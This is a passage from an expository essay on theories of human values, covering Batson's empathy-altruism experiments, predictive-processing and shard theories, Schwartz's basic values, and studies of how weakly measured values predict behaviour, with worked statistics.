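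The two explanations predict different behaviour when walking away is an easier way to stop feeling bad than helping. If people only want relief, they should help less often when they can leave. But leaving doesn't achieve their goal if they want the other person to be better off.

In an experiment that Batson and his colleagues published in 1981, students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was an actor, and the broadcast was a recording. After two trials she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked each student whether they would take her place. Half the students could leave if they refused, while the rest would have to watch eight more trials. To vary empathy, the researchers had shown each student a questionnaire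 in which Elaine's values and interests were either very similar to the student's own or very different.

The table gives the share who agreed to take the shocks.

| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to leave | 18% | 91% |
| Had to keep watching | 64% | 82% |

Most students with little empathy for Elaine left when they could, as a hedonist would expect. Among students with high empathy, being free to leave did not reduce helping. Each group had only 11 students, so 91% was ten people. But In-Mind's *Altruism* reports more than half a dozen experiments on the same principle, in which low-empathy participants consistently helped less when escape was easy.

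The pattern did not hold when Batson's team told participants that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those with high empathy then helped less if they could leave. The researchers had expected this, because a real desire to help can be outweighed by a stronger desire to avoid pain. That is reasonable, but it means that the altruistic hypothesis, like the egoistic one, can fit either result unless somebody can specify beforehand how much pain would outweigh the desire to help.

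### The egoist's replies

Somebody who feels for Elaine may expect to go on thinking about her, and feeling distressed, after leaving the room. Helping is then the only way to get relief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious reply, since few people would expect to feel fine after abandoning their own mother. Stocks and colleagues tested it in 2009 by varying how easily participants thought they could escape psychologically as well as physically. Empathy was still associated with helping when participants thought they could fairly easily put the victim out of mind.

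Another experiment from Batson's group tested whether people help because they fear disapproval. Students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and had the chance to spend time with her. Some believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know if they refused. The rest returned their answers in sealed envelopes and were told that Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. In both conditions, students who had been encouraged to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had not.

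Others have suggested that people help so that they can share in the victim's relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on this idea. In one, some participants expected to hear whether the person they helped had improved, while others knew they would not. In the other two, participants chose whether to get an update on a needy person after learning that the chance of good news was 20%, 50% or 80%. If empathy makes people want to share the joy, it should increase helping mainly when they will hear the outcome, and it should make them more eager for an update when good news is likely. None of the three experiments produced the predicted pattern.

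Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) proposed instead that people help because they feel that the other person is partly themselves. They measured this "oneness" by asking participants to choose among seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles and to rate how well the word "we" described the relationship. In three studies, oneness, rather than empathy, seemed to account for helping. Batson's group found problems with the methods, and empathy mattered again in two experiments that avoided them. The explanation also has a conceptual problem. Saving for one's own old age is selfish because the saver and the pensioner are the same person, but choosing overlapping circles doesn't show that people believe they are literally the person they help.

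In a preregistered online study of 680 people, McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) confirmed that empathy goes with helping. Their result addresses concerns about small samples but does not show what the helpers ultimately wanted. Some explanations remain largely untested. Religious participants may have feared punishment by an all-knowing God, from whom sealed envelopes hide nothing. Others may have wanted to follow a social norm for its own sake, or helped out of habit. Either of the last two explanations would make egoism false without requiring altruism.

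The clearest evidence against hedonism would be somebody who helps at a sacrifice to themselves, despite expecting that refusing would not make them feel worse, then or later. Egoists in psychology have largely accepted tests of this kind. Cialdini and colleagues list escape, disapproval, guilt and shame as explanations that Batson had tested, and describe the record of Batson's hypothesis against such challenges as impressive. Hedonism in general is harder to test because it doesn't limit which pleasures a helper might be expecting. Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would supply pleasant experiences for life raises the same difficulty. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, but Sober and Wilson note that a hedonist can attribute the refusal to how unpleasant the idea feels at the moment of choice.

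Batson's results make it likely that hedonism is false as a claim about all behaviour, since a single clear exception would refute it. They don't make this certain, and they provide little evidence about how often people act for pleasure.

### Prediction error as the single quantity

A more recent candidate comes from neuroscience. According to theories of predictive processing, the brain is a stack of layers, each of which predicts the signals from the layer below. The difference between prediction and signal, called the prediction error, passes up the stack so that higher layers can correct their predictions.

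A system can also remove an error by acting. Suppose it predicts that a room is at 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 17. The system can lower its prediction to 17, which is learning, or turn on the heating until the thermometer reads 20, which is acting. A thermostat can only do the second, because its setting is fixed. The single rule "reduce the error" can thus cover both belief and action, which is a large part of the theory's appeal.

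The obvious objection is the dark-room problem. A dark, silent room is very easy to predict, so anybody who wanted only to avoid prediction errors should find one and stay there. The standard answer is that some predictions cannot change. If the body permanently "predicts" that it is fed and warm, then hunger is itself a prediction error, and staying in the room would soon cause it.

Gordon Worley, who works on AI safety, has proposed that prediction error is the basis of human values. On this view, the brain consists of many simple control systems, like thermostats. Each sends a positive signal when its error is small, a negative one when its error is large, and a neutral one when it has too little information. "Good" and "bad" are names for how these signals feel. Worley uses this to explain why familiar things are comforting, why unpredictable people seem creepy, and why it hurts when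 something familiar changes. Mixed feelings arise when different systems send different signals.

Worley hopes the theory will give AI developers a more precise account of human values than they can infer from behaviour, because researchers could look for the signals directly in the brain. But Worley also says the theory has a similar standing to evolutionary psychology, with the same danger of "just-so stories", plausible explanations that nobody can check.

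### Curiosity and the flexible prediction

Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of rational agents, objected that people often seek surprise. Engineers who build learning systems have found it useful to reward the systems for entering unfamiliar situations, because a system that avoids surprise explores too little. Curiosity helps animals in a similar way, so it would be odd if they had evolved a drive to avoid surprise. Demski suspects that people like making progress in understanding. Television static is completely unpredictable, but it is boring because there is nothing to learn from it. Music holds attention by setting up patterns and then breaking them.

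Demski adds that the evidence for a love of the familiar is weaker than it looks. Somebody who has learned which dishes they like will order them repeatedly. An observer might conclude that they enjoy predictability, when they just enjoy those dishes. Almost any creature that knows its environment well will seem to love the familiar, whatever it values.

Worley replied that surprise can be good if another control system expects a certain amount of it. When life becomes too predictable, that system registers an error, which a person feels as restlessness. Demski doubted that this would work, because every other part of the brain would act to avoid surprise, and the one part that acted to increase it would have to overpower them all. Worley answered that some parts of the brain could have much more influence over behaviour than others.

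A deeper objection is that a suitably chosen "prediction" can encode any goal. The mathematics is short. In formal versions of the theory, the surprise of an outcome o is −ln P(o), where P(o) is the probability that the system assigns to it. Take any utility function U over a finite list of outcomes, and let the system assign each outcome the probability

P(o) = e^U(o) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^U over all the outcomes. Then −ln P(o) = ln Z − U(o). Since ln Z is the same for every outcome, the least surprising outcome is always the one with the highest utility.

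This is the logit formula with μ = 1, so Ana's 57% chance of choosing the bank becomes a 57% "prediction" that she will work there. The surprises are 0.55 for the bank and 0.85 for the clinic. Ana minimises surprise by joining the bank, but U already contained all the information about what she wants.

"Prediction" plays two roles here that ordinary speech distinguishes. If Ana predicts rain, she plans for it, whereas if she wants rain, she pays attention to the chance that it won't come. When a brain holds a "prediction" fixed and changes the world to match it, most people would call that a goal. Worley largely accepted this point about words, agreed to talk of "set points" instead, and conceded that the theory increasingly looked like one about control systems in general. That is a plausible view of the brain, but it no longer identifies one thing that everybody values. A set point for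 blood sugar and one for company are different goals, even if similar circuits regulate both. Demski asked why, in that case, we should not just say that people minimise "some kind of error".

A similar dispute concerns whether AI systems will have goals of this kind. William Ratoff argued that human goals consist in minimising prediction error, and that AI systems are likely to work the same way. Beren Millidge disputes this in *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), and warns that an AI could have almost any utility function, most of which would not make it friendly to humans.

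Someone who sought more surprise when they were already at their set point would be evidence against the theory. To recognise such a case, researchers would have to measure the set point without inferring it from the behaviour. One critic pointed out to Worley that children and creative friends can be unpredictable and delightful, while solitary confinement is predictable and awful, and asked what would count as evidence against the theory. Worley offered explanations based on set points but admitted that they bordered on just-so stories, and looked to better brain scans for the real test. Even a negative result might not lead Worley to drop the theory, because Worley thinks it would remain useful if the brain turned out not to consist of such control systems. The theory's main defender therefore does not currently accept a behavioural test that it could clearly fail.

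### How a simple signal can produce complicated values

Even if the brain learns from one simple signal, it wouldn't follow that people want only that signal or that their values are simple. A reward can cause someone to come to want something other than the reward itself.

Consider a basic learning rule. Each activity has a strength S, which starts at 0, and after each reward r the brain updates it:

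new S = old S + 0.5 × (r − old S).

Suppose Ana's friends laugh each time she tells a joke, which gives her a reward of 1. After three jokes, the strength of her joke-telling has risen from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Her older sister's jokes get no laughs, but her teachers praise her for being neat, so her neatness gains strength instead. The sisters learn by the same rule and from the same kind of reward, but they come to care about different things. The term in brackets is also a prediction error, but a pleasant surprise makes it positive and strengthens the behaviour, so this system would not learn to avoid surprises as such.

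Quintin Pope and Alex Turner built a theory of human values on this idea. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the AI research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Over time these form a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like the ones that produced it. On this theory, a person's values are the collection of their shards. Ana's friendship shard may strongly influence how she spends Saturday evening but have almost no influence on how she fills in a tax return. This conflicts with the idea that one set of weights applies everywhere.

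The theory is hard to test through behaviour, because the right history of rewards could produce almost any set of values. One defender acknowledged this when asked for a falsifiable prediction, and said the best way to refute the theory would be to attack its assumptions, for instance by showing that the brain does not learn by reinforcement. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with what psychologists know about learning and finds that its emphasis on context fits well with conditioning. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make values less tied to particular situations than it suggests.

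The reward signal may not be a single quantity either. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* divides the brain into a learning part, such as the neocortex, and a "steering" part that controls what the learning part learns from and when. On this account, the steering part's signals resemble the reward functions that engineers use to train AI, but are much more varied and differ between species.

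### Values as learned concepts

Millidge gives a more detailed account of how simple rewards lead to complicated values, but describes it as speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects". Culture has a much larger role in this account. When people are hungry or cold, basic rewards are strong and largely determine what they do. Once those needs are met, such rewards are rarer and leave people a lot of freedom. People then act on ideas about what somebody like them should do, which they learn mostly from those around them.

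In this account, a value such as justice starts as a concept. Children learn it much as they learn the concept of a chair, by hearing how others use the word, and it motivates them only once the brain's reward system attaches good or bad feelings to it, often through praise and blame. People can then make plans to pursue it, and eventually form habits of thought that persist after the reasons for them are gone.

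The brain stores related concepts close together, so feelings about one can spread to its neighbours. Millidge uses this to explain why certain political opinions go together. Someone who approves of policy X and constantly hears policy Y mentioned alongside it may come to like Y, even if the two have no logical connection. Experimenters could test this explanation by pairing unrelated policies and measuring whether attitudes shift, so it is easier to test than the theory that all values are prediction errors.

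Millidge concludes that philosophers who try to reduce moral judgements to one coherent system are bound to fail, because nothing in the process that creates values makes them coherent. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning and steering systems, thought this went too far, because even if there is no particular reason to expect the philosophers to succeed, that doesn't show they will fail.

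Byrnes also questioned the emphasis on language. Many words have two meanings, and people can easily value one without the other. Some people also struggle to put their values into words, and some have much less of an inner monologue than others. Millidge replied that "linguistic" was meant to cover abstract concepts in general. They disagreed more substantially over social status. Byrnes considers it a basic reward, like food for a hungry person, that remains strong in comfortable lives. Millidge accepted that status is rewarding but argued that culture determines how people pursue it, so the same drive can lead one person to give money away and another to buy a sports car.

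Byrnes agreed that a basic drive doesn't explain behaviour directly. Social drives and experience had taught Byrnes that acting with integrity is good, but Byrnes now wants to do so to some extent even when nobody could ever find out. A person can start out wanting something as a means to approval and end up wanting it for its own sake. Piccinini and Schulz, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, similarly count wanting somebody else's welfare for its own sake as altruistic even if the person acquired that desire through rewards, although they call this "non-classical" altruism.

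### Many kinds of value

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that a single scale can rank every option and still obscure important differences. His examples include three vegans: one who worries about health, one who objects to killing animals and one who is allergic to animal proteins. A utility function might give all three the same low number for a steak, which could correctly predict what they would choose tonight but would not show how their responses would differ if the facts changed. If a convincing study found that steak was good for the heart, the first might order one while the others would not. If a laboratory grew the meat without harming any animal, the second might be tempted, and the third would still get a rash.

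Miller lists several ways that kinds of value differ. People readily trade off one hotel preference against another, but many refuse to trade off a religious commandment or a wedding vow against anything. Some values predict others, as religion predicts what a person won't eat. People are usually honest about whether they like aisle seats, but less so about their politics. Values also differ in how strongly they run in families, how they spread through a culture, and when in life they settle. A disgust for certain foods may be fixed by age ten, while tastes in cuisine keep changing for decades.

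Miller also points out that at least 30 subfields of psychology study some kind of value. This is weaker evidence, because universities can divide a subject into many fields whether or not it has a few underlying causes. The differences between kinds of value do not rule out a common origin either, since a single learning rule could have produced all of them. Sorting values into kinds is still useful in practice, because knowing which kind a preference belongs to helps people predict when it will change and whether money could change it.

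## Small sets of basic values and how well they predict conduct

Psychologists most often classify values using Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes people by how much importance they attach to each of ten basic values. Schwartz defines a basic value as a goal that guides a person across situations, such as work and home. Ten is a small enough number to make these values a serious candidate for explaining behaviour with a small set, and researchers have compared people's scores on them with their behaviour in many areas of life.

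### Ten values in a circle

| Value | What the person aims for | Parts in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought, action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Undivided |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance, resources, face |
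| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Personal, societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules, interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping up cultural and religious customs | Undivided |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring, dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern, tolerance, nature |

Pleasure, which psychological hedonists consider the only ultimate aim, is one of ten values here. The rows are ordered so that neighbouring values tend to be compatible. The last row also neighbours the first, so the ten values form a circle in which those on opposite sides conflict. If Ana spends Christmas hitchhiking through Peru, she acts on stimulation and self-direction, but she can't keep up her family's customs on the same day. She may still care about both the travel and the customs, and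 go home next year.

*Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) compares the circle to the range of colours, where one shade runs into the next. Schwartz had called the division into ten values "arbitrary" from the start. The 2012 version divides the circle into nineteen, adding humility to the parts in the table. Finer divisions sometimes predict better. In data from Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued societal security tended to expect bad consequences from immigration, while valuing personal security did not predict this. Researchers can also merge neighbouring values into four groups, or even two, so on this view the number of basic values depends on how much detail the researcher needs.

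### From answers to a map

In the questionnaire for the nineteen values, people read 57 short descriptions of a person, three for each value, and rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. Suppose Ana answers 5, 6 and 4 to the descriptions about independent thought. Her raw score is the average, 5. Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating across all the values. If Ana's average is 4.2, her centred score is +0.8, which places independent thought fairly high among her values. Ben gives the same three answers but averages 5.4 across all the values, so his centred score is −0.4 and independent thought ranks fairly low among his.

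These scores come from what Ana reports about herself, while the weights in her choice between the bank and the clinic come from what she chooses. Schwartz's theory also has no equivalent of the weighted sum V for predicting a particular choice from the scores.

Researchers use multidimensional scaling to turn the scores into a circle. A computer places each questionnaire item on a flat map, putting two items close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. If the theory is right, the items for each value should fill one region, and the regions should follow the predicted order. Schwartz and colleagues looked for the finer divisions in maps from 344 samples in 83 countries, then tested a new questionnaire on 6,059 people in ten countries. They found that the nineteen values were distinct and that their order largely matched the prediction.

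This is good evidence about how people's answers fit together. There are 181,440 ways to arrange ten values in a circle, counting mirror images as one, so the predicted order is unlikely to appear by chance. Centring doesn't create it either. Centred scores add up to zero, so if nineteen values vary equally, the average correlation between them must be −1/18, or about −0.06. That pushes every pair apart by a similar small amount, which cannot explain why stimulation ends up near hedonism and far from tradition. But researchers judge partly by eye where one region ends and the next begins. The map might also show only how people like to describe themselves, in which case it could be useless for predicting what they do.

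### What a correlation of 0.3 means

Most tests of the theory report correlations between value scores and behaviour. A correlation of 0 means that a straight-line rule based on the value score predicts behaviour no better than guessing the average for everybody, and 1 means that it predicts perfectly. For correlations in between, the rule is less accurate than the number suggests.

Suppose we know how highly a thousand people value stimulation and how often each goes to parties. Rescale both measures to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the correlation is r, the best straight-line prediction of somebody's party-going is r times their stimulation score. With r = 0.3, a person one unit above average on stimulation is predicted to be 0.3 units above average on party-going. The predictions have a variance of 0.3² × 1 =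 0.09, out of a total of 1, so the stimulation scores explain 9% of the variance in party-going and leave 91% unexplained.

A correlation of 0.3 between valuing stimulation and going to parties explains 9% of the variance in party-going and reduces the typical prediction error by only about 5%. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of the people who value stimulation more than average also go to more parties than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That difference could be useful to someone selling party supplies to a million people, but it is little help in predicting what one person will do. A correlation of 0.1 explains just 1% of the variance. Some of the unexplained variance may be impossible for any model to predict, so completeness, a measure discussed later, counts only the predictable part.

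### Acts chosen to express a value

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, gave the theory a fairly favourable test by choosing in advance common behaviours that ought to express each of the ten values. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. The behaviours also formed much the same circle as the values. This supports the theory better than the questionnaire maps alone, because it suggests the conflicts between values extend to what people report doing.

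Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms hide some of the influence of values. If nearly everybody visits a sick parent because others expect it, people will visit whether they care a great deal about benevolence or only a little. The correlation between valuing benevolence and visiting will then be close to zero, even though benevolence might still be why some people go.

That is a plausible explanation of the weak correlations, but it doesn't support the claim that a few personal values explain all behaviour. Where a norm is strong enough to make everyone act alike, a model needs to include the norm. The value of conformity is a poor substitute for the norm in predicting who gives in to social pressure, because it is itself one of the four values with only marginal links to behaviour.

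### 209 everyday acts

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019) tested how values relate to a wide range of everyday acts in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*. They used an existing list of 209 acts, from ironing to going to a casino, so that they would not test only behaviour picked for its connection to a value. They asked 703 people in Poland how often they had done each act in the past year. About two weeks later, the same people filled in the questionnaire for the nineteen values. The researchers then correlated every value with every act, adjusting for age and gender.

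Most of the correlations were weak. Some of the larger ones were:

| Value | Act | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | Listening to a religious programme | 0.37 | 14% |
| Self-direction (thought) | Buying a book | 0.32 | 10% |
| Hedonism | Getting drunk | 0.26 | 7% |
| Universalism (nature) | Changing a habit to help the environment | 0.25 | 6% |
| Power (dominance) | Ironing | −0.17 | 3% |

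The highest figure is unsurprising, because "tradition" in this theory includes keeping up religious customs, and people who value those customs can be expected to listen to religious programmes.

Other results were hard to interpret. Giving money to charity correlated at only 0.05 with universalism-concern, the value of equality and protection for all people, and at 0.13 with societal security. Skimina and colleagues found clear patterns for four of the nineteen values, weak ones for six and no noticeable pattern for nine. They point out that the list had few acts from work or from dealings with other people, where achievement and benevolence would show most. The correlations were somewhat weaker than those for personality traits in an earlier study of the same list. The average of the ten strongest correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 across the values, and from 0.18 to 0.36 across the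 "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion.

Measurement error can explain only a little of the weakness of these correlations. The average reliability of the value scores was 0.74, on a scale where 1 means no random error. At that level, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.30. Errors in people's memory of what they did would lower the observed correlation further.

Researchers also risk explaining every result after the fact. People who cared more about protecting nature went fishing or hunting slightly more often, with a correlation of 0.14. Skimina and colleagues count this as enjoying nature, but a negative correlation could have been explained just as easily by saying that such people avoid harming animals. They describe the study as exploratory and made no predictions, so its results are more useful for generating hypotheses than for testing the theory.

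### Adding acts together

When values correlate only weakly with single acts, defenders of value theories can reasonably reply that values might still predict patterns of behaviour well. Any single act depends on many chance circumstances, such as the weather or a friend's invitation. Over many acts, the effects of these circumstances should partly cancel out, while the influence of a lasting value builds up.

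The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose that each of k acts correlates at r with a value, and that any two of the acts correlate at ρ with each other. The total of the acts then correlates with the value at

R = k·r / √(k + k(k − 1)·ρ).

If a value correlates at r = 0.15 with each act, and the acts correlate at ρ = 0.1 with each other, the value explains 2% of the variance in a single act. Its correlation with ten acts combined is 0.34, which explains 12%. As the number of acts, k, grows, this combined correlation, R, approaches a limit of r/√ρ, which here is 0.47, or 22% of the variance. The limit exists because the acts share other causes, such as money or free time, whose effects don't cancel out when the acts are combined.

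Skimina and colleagues found larger correlations for groups of acts. When they combined the ten acts most strongly related to each value, the totals correlated with the values at between 0.25 and 0.45, averaging 0.32. Correlations in this range account for 6% to 20% of the variance, and the average accounts for about 10%.

These figures are too high, though, because Skimina and colleagues picked the ten acts with the strongest correlations in the same data. In a sample of 703 people, the correlation between two unrelated things is typically about 0.04 above or below zero. The ten largest of 209 such chance correlations would average about 0.09. If the ten acts were also unrelated to each other, their total would correlate with the value at about 0.28 by chance alone. The figure would be lower for acts that go together, such as praying and attending church. The correlations of 0.45 for tradition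 and independent thought are well above anything chance would produce, but those of 0.25 for tolerance and face might be mostly chance. A fair test would pick the acts using half of the people and measure the correlation in the other half.

Another defence is that a correlation across a whole sample mixes people who care deeply about a value with people who hardly care about it. In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues studied between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults and found that highly important values correlated significantly more strongly with behaviour one and two years later than less important values did. So Ana's top values may predict her later behaviour better than the overall correlations suggest, and the values she cares less about may predict it worse.

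### Values in the moment

Even according to the aggregation defence, lasting values are a poor guide to single acts. Perhaps a value influences a single act only when something in the situation brings it to mind. Skimina and colleagues distinguish value traits (what matters to a person in general) from value states (what matters to them during a particular act). Someone who greatly values benevolence does not act on it all day, but may be quicker than others to notice when a friend needs help.

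To study these momentary values, the researchers sent 374 people in Poland seven prompts a day for a week through a phone app. At each prompt, people wrote down what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated how important each of nine values had been to them during the activity. The analysis covers 9,416 freely chosen acts from 369 of the participants. It excludes another 4,254 acts, nearly a third of those reported, that people said were imposed on them by someone else or by circumstances. Excluding these is reasonable in a study of personal values, but a theory of all behaviour would have to cover them.

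In this second study, Skimina and colleagues picked out the acts during which people had rated a value as unusually important, and counted which values went with which activities. For watching television, 49% of these links were to hedonism. For preparing for school, 43% were to achievement, and for travelling by car, bus, train or plane, 44% were to personal security. They did not report correlations between people's values and how often they do things.

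Lasting and momentary values were sometimes related differently to the same activity. In the first study, people who cared more about personal security went jogging slightly less often (−0.14). Yet in the second study, 13% of the strong links during exercise were to personal security. Exercise may bring the risk of injury to mind, or people may exercise to protect their health. We can't tell which from the ratings, because a value may come to mind as a result of the activity rather than being the reason for it.

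Of the 17 common activities that Skimina and colleagues examined closely, 14 were linked to several values, and a few were linked to values on opposite sides of the circle. Creative hobbies, for example, went with benevolence on some occasions and with achievement or stimulation on others. If opposing values lead different people to the same act, their effects can cancel out, leaving the act correlated with neither value. Values could therefore have a strong influence on an act even when the correlation is near zero. But this also makes the theory harder to refute, since a supporter can attribute any missing correlation to motives that cancel out. To test that explanation, researchers would have to say beforehand which people have which motive.

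The wording of the questions also caused problems. The item for power was to "gain some advantage for yourself", and power was the value most strongly linked to sleeping. Skimina and colleagues concluded that people had understood the item as any personal benefit, rather than as wealth or control.

### General and specific moral values

The reviews and studies discussed in *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) give little reason to think that moral values predict conduct any better, even though people often treat them as binding. Where earlier studies found significant correlations between general moral values and specific moral behaviour, these did not exceed 0.2 to 0.3, so the values explained at most 4% to 9% of the variance in behaviour.

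Van den Berg and colleagues ran three studies in the Netherlands. Instead of Schwartz's questionnaire, they used questionnaires from two theories of morality, with items on how much people care about fairness, harm or loyalty. The first study had 2,320 participants and covered voluntary work and informal care for others. The second had 1,396 and covered obedience to the rules of the first COVID-19 lockdown. The third had 2,379 and covered eating chicken and eating meat replacements. It also measured moral values about animals, for example with a statement that society has a duty to promote animal welfare.

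The table shows how much of the variance in each behaviour is explained by age, gender and education alone, and how much is explained when the moral values are added.

| Behaviour | Age, gender and education | Plus general moral values | Plus values about animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of informal care | 1.6% | 1.7% | |
| Hygiene in lockdown | 8.9% | 10.7% | |
| Not visiting vulnerable people | 4.4% | 5.7% | |
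| Keeping a distance from others | 8.2% | 10.9% | |
| Days eating chicken | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| Eating meat replacements | 4.7% | 5.2% | 9.9% |

General moral values never added more than 2.7 percentage points. They did not significantly predict voluntary work, which is not in the table because it was a yes-or-no question. For meat replacements, values about animals added 4.7 points, compared with 0.5 for general values. General values no longer made a significant difference once values about animals were in the model. For chicken the gain was tiny, which may be a fault of the question, since someone who gives up chicken may eat more beef.

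These results also suggest that adding up repetitions of one kind of act is not enough to support the aggregation defence. People reported how many days they had eaten chicken over four weeks, or how many hours a week they had provided care over a year. Chance influences should largely have cancelled out over those periods, yet general values still predicted almost nothing. The defence works better for a mixture of different acts that have little in common except the value, so it is less informative about any one of them.

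Van den Berg and colleagues attribute the weakness to the number of steps between a value and an act. A person has to notice that the value is at stake, judge which act it favours, intend to do it and then carry it out. If each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, the value would lead to the act only 24% of the time. The judgement is especially hard to predict. A civil servant who puts fairness above loyalty may refuse to help a friend get a permit, but would probably save that friend before a stranger if both were drowning.

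Van den Berg and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the studies, which used shortened questionnaires. The lockdown study also relied on a convenience sample with many young and highly educated people. The general finding agrees with earlier research, but the evidence for the advantage of specific values comes from two food questions, only one of which shows a large gain.

If that advantage is real, it requires a more complex model, as such gains usually do. With separate values for animals, the climate and tax, the list would soon have far more than ten or nineteen entries, and the items would increasingly resemble direct questions about what people do.

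### Consistent directions, small effects

Weak correlations can still show what kind of motive underlies a behaviour. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors*, a meta-analysis of prosocial and antisocial behaviour, compares how each relates to the whole structure of values. This can show whether harming others is the reverse of helping them. If it is, every value that correlates positively with helping should correlate negatively, and equally strongly, with harming. A value that predicted one but not the other would suggest a separate motive.

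*Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours (2024)* combines four datasets with 176,216 people in 78 countries. People whose values and traits were more focused on others generally reported more prosocial behaviour and attitudes, such as helping and volunteering, and less that was antisocial, such as theft and violence. In a sample that large, even a correlation of 0.01 would be about four times the typical chance error, so we can be confident of the direction of the relationship but can't conclude that values are a strong influence. Some of the results also concern attitudes, and condoning theft is not the same as stealing.

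### Declared and enacted values

So far the question has been whether people who score higher than others on a value act on it more. Another question is whether people act on the values they rank highest when their values conflict. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared rankings of values with the choices made in such conflicts. They took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and used language models to write possible responses, each expressing one of Schwartz's ten values. In one example, a separated parent learns that their three-year-old is about to meet the other parent's new partner at a party. The options include insisting on being consulted, proposing a meeting, and reminding the other parent of the family's traditions.

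Huang and colleagues kept the answers of 47 participants, who completed a questionnaire about their values and then chose among four options in each of about 107 scenarios. The questionnaire scored ten declared values, and the choices gave a score for each enacted value, based on how often it was chosen. The correlation between declared and enacted values was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for ten language models released in 2024 and 2025.

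This 0.41 is not directly comparable with the earlier correlations, because it is calculated across ten values rather than across people. It is also based on choices on a screen, which required no sacrifice, rather than on conduct. When the same scenario was repeated with its options in a different order, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time, which limits how closely their choices could match anything else.

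The options themselves may explain part of the gap. Reminding a former partner of family traditions could be poor advice about a bouncy castle, even for someone who cares deeply about tradition. The comparison between people and models supports this. The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 to 1.00, and the models' choices correlated at 0.99 with the human average. Individual people differed widely, with correlations between pairs ranging from −0.79 to 0.98. If people on average and ten separately built models all favour the same options, some options are probably more sensible in most situations.

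Huang and colleagues also told four of the models which value to follow. The models were right 88.7% of the time when asked to pick the option that best fitted the value. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. The largest drop was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Although the difference was small, recognising what a value recommends and choosing accordingly are evidently separate abilities, at least in these models.

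### Values written out in words

All these tests describe a person with a short list of numbers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary language instead. A language model reads some of a person's ratings, for example of whether various comments are hateful, and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model then uses only this description to predict the person's other ratings. If the description captures something general about the person, the predictions should improve.

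Sorensen and colleagues measured the improvement by the second model's average loss, where the loss is −ln P and P is the probability the model gave to the rating the person chose. The usable information in a description is the amount by which it lowers this loss. Suppose the model gives the chosen rating a probability of 50% with no information about the person, 57% with the description and 60% with the original ratings. The losses are 0.693, 0.562 and 0.511. The description lowers the loss by 0.131 and the original ratings lower it by 0.182, so the description keeps 72% of the usable information.

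In the real data, the best descriptions kept more than 70% of what the model could learn from a person's earlier ratings. This was true in each of the four large datasets, which covered American opinion surveys, hate speech, offensive chatbot conversations and moral judgements. A description that keeps this much can still improve the predictions only modestly, as in the invented numbers, because the 70% is not a share of all the differences between people. In the moral judgements, the "raters" were written values, rights and duties, each of which Sorensen and colleagues treated as if it were one person.

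The descriptions predicted better than demographic details such as age and education, except in the opinion surveys, where those details included people's politics. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted the raters into groups and gave each group a single description. With two groups, the descriptions kept 60% of the usable information for the chatbot conversations and 51% for the opinion surveys. With eight, they did about as well as a separate description for each person. The group descriptions kept much less of the information about hate speech and moral judgements.

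This is some of the better evidence that a small number of value descriptions can capture how people differ, but each set of descriptions covers only one kind of judgement. One of the two descriptions for the chatbot conversations includes the phrase "High tolerance for offensive language". It predicts well whether somebody will call a remark offensive, but probably not whether they will look after a sick neighbour. The eight descriptions that work for opinion surveys are different, so a model of both surveys and chatbot conversations would need both sets. Sorensen and colleagues also did not test whether any of the descriptions predict what people do apart from giving ratings.

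## Choices that one fixed scale does not reproduce

Questionnaires may predict conduct badly because they measure values badly. If so, better measurement might still find that each person has one fixed scale that settles every choice. But some patterns of choice would be impossible for anyone with such a scale, whether or not researchers could measure it. Psychologists and economists have been looking for these patterns since the 1950s.

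### Preferences that run in a circle

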